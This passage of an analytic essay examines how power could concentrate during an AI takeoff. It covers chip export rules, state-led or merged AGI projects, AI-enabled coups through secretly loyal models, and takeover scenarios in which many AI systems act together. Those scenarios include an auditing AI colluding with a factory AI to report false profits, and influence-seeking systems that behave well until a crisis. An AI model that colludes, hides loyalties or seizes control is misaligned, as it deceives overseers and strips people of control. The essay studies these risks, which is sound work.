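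Low training costs help followers much more if they know the method. Once a method is public, or a rival has copied it, a project with $140 million and enough chips can train a model that might have cost the original developer billions of dollars in experiments. If the method stays secret, the same project may not know how to train such a model.

How fast a project with less compute can catch up depends on how quickly the compute needed to match an older model falls. If it falls sixfold a year, a developer with one-sixteenth of the leader's compute would need about 19 months to match the leader's present model. If it falls 60-fold a year, the rate suggested by *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, the developer would need only eight months. A critic of that estimate objected that it depends mainly on including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge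 amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Followers can overtake such inefficient models with little compute, but they should not expect the same when the leader is also the most efficient developer, as Anthropic believes it is.

### The American rule on remote access to chips

Governments can change the balance between projects by restricting access to hardware. Earlier American export controls covered shipping advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close that gap, according to BIS (2026), the US export-control bureau.

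The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. On the same assumptions as the cost estimate above, 750 chips could do about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in three months. Finishing a run of 10^26 operations in that time would take about 32,000 chips, over 40 times the limit.

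Splitting the work between sites does not avoid the limit if the sites share computing resources. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule counts linked data centres together and includes access through intermediaries. The rule can also apply to chips a foreign data centre already has, if the centre later starts using them for a restricted customer. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

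The rule will not affect all Chinese developers equally. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), said that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. If Moonshot loses all overseas access, it expects its major releases to come a year or more apart instead of six months, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that data centres in China could not make up the shortfall.

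The two American defences affect different stages of development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly slows the refinement of existing models, while limits on computing power hurt the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. Both affect Zhipu's GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. The Business Times reported that better defences against distillation had helped to delay it, and that the chip rule could push its release into 2027. Zhipu has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If so, better design can still make up for part of the chip shortage.

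Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. The Institute for Progress's figures also suggest that a developer's lag would grow, by about three months if the rule halved its compute and nothing else changed. Chinese developers would still be competing, but in a software-driven takeoff lasting a year or two, nine months might be too far behind to matter.

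In a longer takeoff, the rule could have the opposite effect. Chinese developers that lose access to Nvidia's chips have a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, and their orders would help pay for a supply chain that the United States does not control. Triolo called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can support long training runs at close to the performance of Western systems. If it can, a rule that extends the American lead in software would also have strengthened China's position in a takeoff that depends on building more chips.

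## Can power concentrate while several projects stay level?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could remain as evenly matched after a takeoff as before it, while power passed to one government, a handful of executives or the AI systems themselves. The number of projects measures how widely development is spread, and Barnett treated control over what AI does as a separate matter. Most of the dispute between Kokotajlo and his critics is about one project pulling ahead of the others, so it mostly doesn't address these cases.

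### A state above its companies

Christiano thought that a major power could pull far ahead but that a company probably could not, because of the difference in size. A company with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and he thought anything that large would be a coalition of states. A smaller company with more computing power than any single rival could dominate only if size brought enormous advantages that the market had somehow failed to exploit.

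States start much closer to that scale than companies do. Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar writes in *Extreme power concentration* that no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

States can also tax, which, as Kokotajlo noted, frees them from the funding problem a secretive company faces. Suppose the world's spending on AI research doubles every year. A company that starts with a tenth of that spending and raises the same sum each year has little more than 1 per cent after three years. A government that starts with a tenth and funds its project with a fixed share of tax revenue still has a tenth if that revenue grows as fast as AI spending. It can keep every discovery secret without losing income, because companies that sell AI openly fund its project through their taxes. Those companies can meanwhile stay level with one another.

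A state may also own an asset that makes an AI decisive, even if many projects could build that AI. A reader of Kokotajlo's 2019 essay imagined an AI that was good only at planning nuclear strikes. Many companies could build it, but only the United States, Russia and China had the arsenals to gain much from it. The first of these states to adopt it would have a temporary advantage over the other two, though the reader doubted that the state would risk a first strike.

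The gap in power between two states can grow even if the leader's lead in time stays the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a group that is further along the same economic growth curve as everyone else. A one-year lead gives the group about 3.5 per cent more output than the others when the economy doubles every 20 years, but twice their output when it doubles every year.

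Rival states can tax too, so this argument applies to a government trying to outspend a secretive company, but not to one trying to outspend another government with a boom of its own. To pull ahead of other states, a government would still need a head start, a larger economy or better access to chips. The United States has all three now, but nuclear deterrence would limit what it could do with them.

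### One national project

A government could go further and merge its companies' AI work. By the Institute for Progress's figures, each doubling of computing power moves a project ahead by about three months, so pooling three equal stocks of chips would put the combined project about five months further ahead of outsiders. Pooling secrets might help less, because the American leaders have probably made many of the same discoveries. The merged project would have 900 ideas only if each company brought 300 that nobody else had.

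Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares such a merger with leaving several projects in place. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the mental work that people do.) It identifies three ways in which a merger would concentrate power:

- No other Western project would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, or a commercial reason to do so.
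- The merged project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have worse AI.
- The project would work more closely with the government. Several companies have to share the attention of one president, but a single project would have it to itself.

The effects on safety and security are harder to predict. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but China might respond by merging its own projects, speeding up its work, or blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the American project. A single project would have fewer systems to protect from thieves and more money to protect them. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it became large enough, its staff and buildings would give thieves more ways in.

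Forethought's best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It is very uncertain about this, but argues that readers should not be very confident that a merger would be good. Its view would change if merging were the only way to protect models from theft, or if China had too few chips to speed up. The judgement also depends on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Its authors put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher might accept more concentrated power to reduce racing.

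Forethought disputes the claim, made by some supporters of a merger, that it will happen anyway and governments should therefore do it early and well. Rising costs push towards fewer projects, but not necessarily towards one. Suppose AGI would bring in $250 billion and each project costs $100 billion. Two projects could split the revenue equally and both make a profit, but a third would put all three at a loss. Competition law also works against monopoly, and a government can buy AI for national security from several contractors.

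The other argument for inevitability is that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage once AI does its research. Forethought takes this risk seriously but thinks governments could prevent it by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and nothing else changes, a tenfold gap equals about 15 months of progress. In a fast takeoff, the same gap would equal much less time but might still be decisive.

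A Western merger would also leave China's developers outside. The likely result is two blocs, each with one government in charge of its AI. Power would be much more concentrated than it is now, but still not unipolar.

### What the American government did in 2026

No government merged its leading AI companies in 2026, but the American government moved closer to them. In June, President Trump said the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). People in the industry discussed stakes of 1 to 5 per cent, while Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax that the top companies would pay in stock (Axios, *Trump*, 2026).

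By July, OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about a government stake and hoped other companies would offer similar ones. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a stake would give the government a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Trump later told TIME "I might" when asked about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, and spoke favourably of the government's stake in the chip maker Intel. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that the Intel deal gave the government about 9.9 per cent of the company but no seat on its board. It reports that, as of July, Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the administration.

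Such a stake would give the government money and a motive, but little control. Sanders' plan could give it much more control. If a single public body held and voted the shares, it would probably be the largest shareholder in every leading company, and the companies could stay exactly level while answering to the same owner.

State control also met strong opposition. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against nationalisation. Adam Thierer made a longer case against government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for more state involvement in September, but neither mentioned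 nationalisation. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, accused both companies of wanting government help to shift their legal liabilities.

On 29 September executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a White House accord on outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks. It was voluntary and seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By mid-October it had started work and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its main task is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. Despite its name, it will not work as a research laboratory,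 according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among the force's members. The commission helps enforce the competition law that Forethought counts as an obstacle to a merger. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* adds that intelligence agencies have sought a larger part in evaluating advanced models. The government can already influence several rivals at once, as the National Security Agency's request about cryptography research showed, but the companies still decide what to build.

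### Capture from inside

A person can take control of a large institution without having built it. In 1920 Adolf Hitler belonged to a tiny party, and 13 years later he governed Germany. Cortés gained his army in much the same way. AI could make this kind of capture easier because it reduces the number of people who have to cooperate.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup has always needed soldiers and officials who will follow orders, and they can stop it by refusing. If AI does their work, the group may not need their consent. Large undertakings now require many people. Hadshar's examples are the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon, which needs about 1.5 million.

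Hadshar describes three ways someone could gain control of enough military AI for a coup. The effect of having several level projects depends on which way they use.

| Method | How it works | Would level projects make it harder? |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A government has its military AI trained to obey one official, even against the law | Hardly, since every supplier could meet the same demand |
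| Secret loyalty | A developer hides loyalty to a person or group in AI that it supplies to the state | Yes, since rival experts could test for it and the state could buy from several companies |
| Hacking | An attacker disables or takes over many military systems at once | Yes, if defenders have AI as good as the attacker's |

Open loyalty is the clearest case of power concentrating while projects stay level. Three equal companies might each supply a third of an army's AI, and all of it would obey the same president. Protection against this has to come from law and the military's own rules.

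Insiders at a company can also gain an advantage that doesn't show up in comparisons between companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system and begin to use it for their own ends. Because Anthropic and OpenAI hold back their strongest models, the gap between a company's insiders and the public may be wider than the gap between the companies.

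Capture can also be legal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that leading companies could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or use temporary influence to shape regulations that keep them in front. Hadshar imagines AI tailoring lobbying campaigns to each member of Congress, with offers of money and help with re-election. She does not know how well this would work, since people may already be good at resisting persuasion. Evenly matched rivals might lobby together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for customers, but all three would gain from lower taxes or weaker liability laws.

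Hadshar's fictional scenario combines a merger with capture. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates its research, and its competitors follow within months. The American government, afraid of China, puts all the country's AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 executives from Apex and a second company can steer the council, because their systems draft most of its proposals and evaluate the options.

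Hadshar acknowledges that controlling one institution is a long way from controlling the world. No government today makes all the important decisions, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies. People who hold power now have strong reasons to defend it, and a plotter may fear that the AI will turn on its user. Capture is therefore most dangerous when the institution is already dominant. A merger of AI projects would add to this danger, because a single national project would hold more power for someone to seize and fewer outsiders would be able to notice.

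### AI systems that act together

The winners discussed so far have been people. Researchers have also described how AI systems could take control, and in many of their scenarios no single system wins. The AI researcher Andrew Critch and Christiano wrote several of the best-known ones.

| Scenario | Pace | AI systems in control | How people lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Sudden | One | It improves itself until nobody can oppose it |
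| Critch's "flash economy" | A few months | Several | They run whole industries, defend their factories and divide up the Earth by agreement |
| Critch's "production web" | Gradual | Many | They maximise output and eventually use up resources that people need to live |
| Christiano's first scenario | Gradual | Many | They pursue flawed targets, such as fewer reported crimes, and slowly gain influence |
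| Christiano's second scenario | Gradual, then a crisis | Many | Systems that seek influence behave well until a shock sets off a chain of failures |
| Kokotajlo's soft takeoff | Gradual | One | It buys more hardware, improves faster than its rivals and pulls ahead |

In a survey by Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett, researchers in AI safety and governance divided the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI among different scenarios. On average they gave 16 per cent to the classic takeover and 34 per cent to Christiano's two scenarios together. They evidently did not think that having many AI systems would by itself protect people.

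Systems from different projects could have a decisive advantage as a group even if none had one alone. The best reason to take this possibility seriously is that the systems are similar. The leading developers use the same basic design and train on much of the same data, and trailing developers copy the leaders' models through distillation. A flaw in how one system learned its goals may therefore appear in many others, and systems with similar goals would cooperate more easily. In a variant of Christiano's first scenario, an AI that runs a factory colludes with the AI that audits it, and the company reports high quarterly profits that it didn't make.

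But two AI systems that share a design may still have incompatible goals if they were trained to serve competing companies, and each could gain by exposing the other. To collude, systems in separate projects would also need a way to communicate unnoticed and some reason to trust each other's promises. A developer could make collusion harder by having a rival's model check its own. Several projects are therefore safer than one to the extent that their AI systems differ, and the number of companies is a poor guide to how much they differ.

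### Losing influence with no winner

People could also lose control without any plot by humans or AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. If AI does most of the work, workers no longer receive most of the income, and businesses have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A state that relies on taxes from AI profits also has less reason to represent its citizens.

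Competition drives this process. A company that insists on human oversight of every important decision will lose business to one that moves faster by letting AI decide, and a country that holds back will fear falling behind. Closely matched projects may therefore make the problem worse, because a company with two rivals only a few weeks behind might not dare to keep people in charge the way a company with a large lead could.

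Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome and a severe one. In the milder one, people grow richer but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the severe one, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described how the milder outcome might look in a democracy. Elections continue, biased AI systems help parties choose the candidates, and the candidate who promises the best state handouts wins. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

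In Hadshar's scenario, power still goes to people. Kulveit and colleagues think much of it might pass to the AI systems, because the systems would make decisions too quickly and in too much detail for their owners to supervise.

The weak point in this argument is the step from incentives to outcomes. Norway's government has long drawn a large share of its revenue from oil and gas, yet the country remains one of the world's most democratic. It was a settled democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state depends less on taxing its citizens' work. However, Norwegians still do nearly all the work in Norway, so they could bring the country to a halt by refusing to work, which people replaced by AI could not do.

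A slow takeoff gives voters time to spread the gains, for instance by giving everyone a share in AI companies. But they have no obvious moment to act, since each step may look like ordinary progress.

### Do billions of users keep power dispersed?

The most direct answer to these worries is Barnett's argument about diffuse control in *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*. He argues that if billions of people direct AI systems towards their own ends, and adjust the systems to suit themselves, the systems are less likely to unite behind one goal, as the kind of AI takeover many people fear would require. On his view, a few companies could dominate both development and hosting without creating that danger.

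This is a good reason to doubt that AI would behave as a single agent, but it applies more to a model's tasks than to its loyalties. A billion people can give one model a billion different tasks, but they are all using a model with the same training, and their differences do not remove any hidden loyalty or dangerous flaw it has. Users who retrain a model can change more, though someone who skilfully hid a loyalty would try to make it survive retraining.

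Owners can also cut users off, as one of Barnett's critics pointed out. Barnett relies on two protections against this, the owners' need for revenue and their contracts, but both could weaken during a takeoff. Customers would have less money to spend if wages fell, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. A contract protects users only while courts can enforce it against the company, and a government that took over the company could change the law. Barnett adds that the AI systems might resist a breach of contract, but customers can't count on them to take their side against the company that trained them.

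Access to frontier AI already depends on permission. Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts to stop distillation, and the American chip rule restricts Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, though neither measure was an attempt to seize power.

Users can fall back on open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw copies they have already downloaded. Those models are some months behind the frontier, and users still need chips to run them. Users who lost access to the best systems would keep most of their power in a takeoff that lasts ten years, but in a one-year takeoff they might lose most of it before open-weight models caught up.
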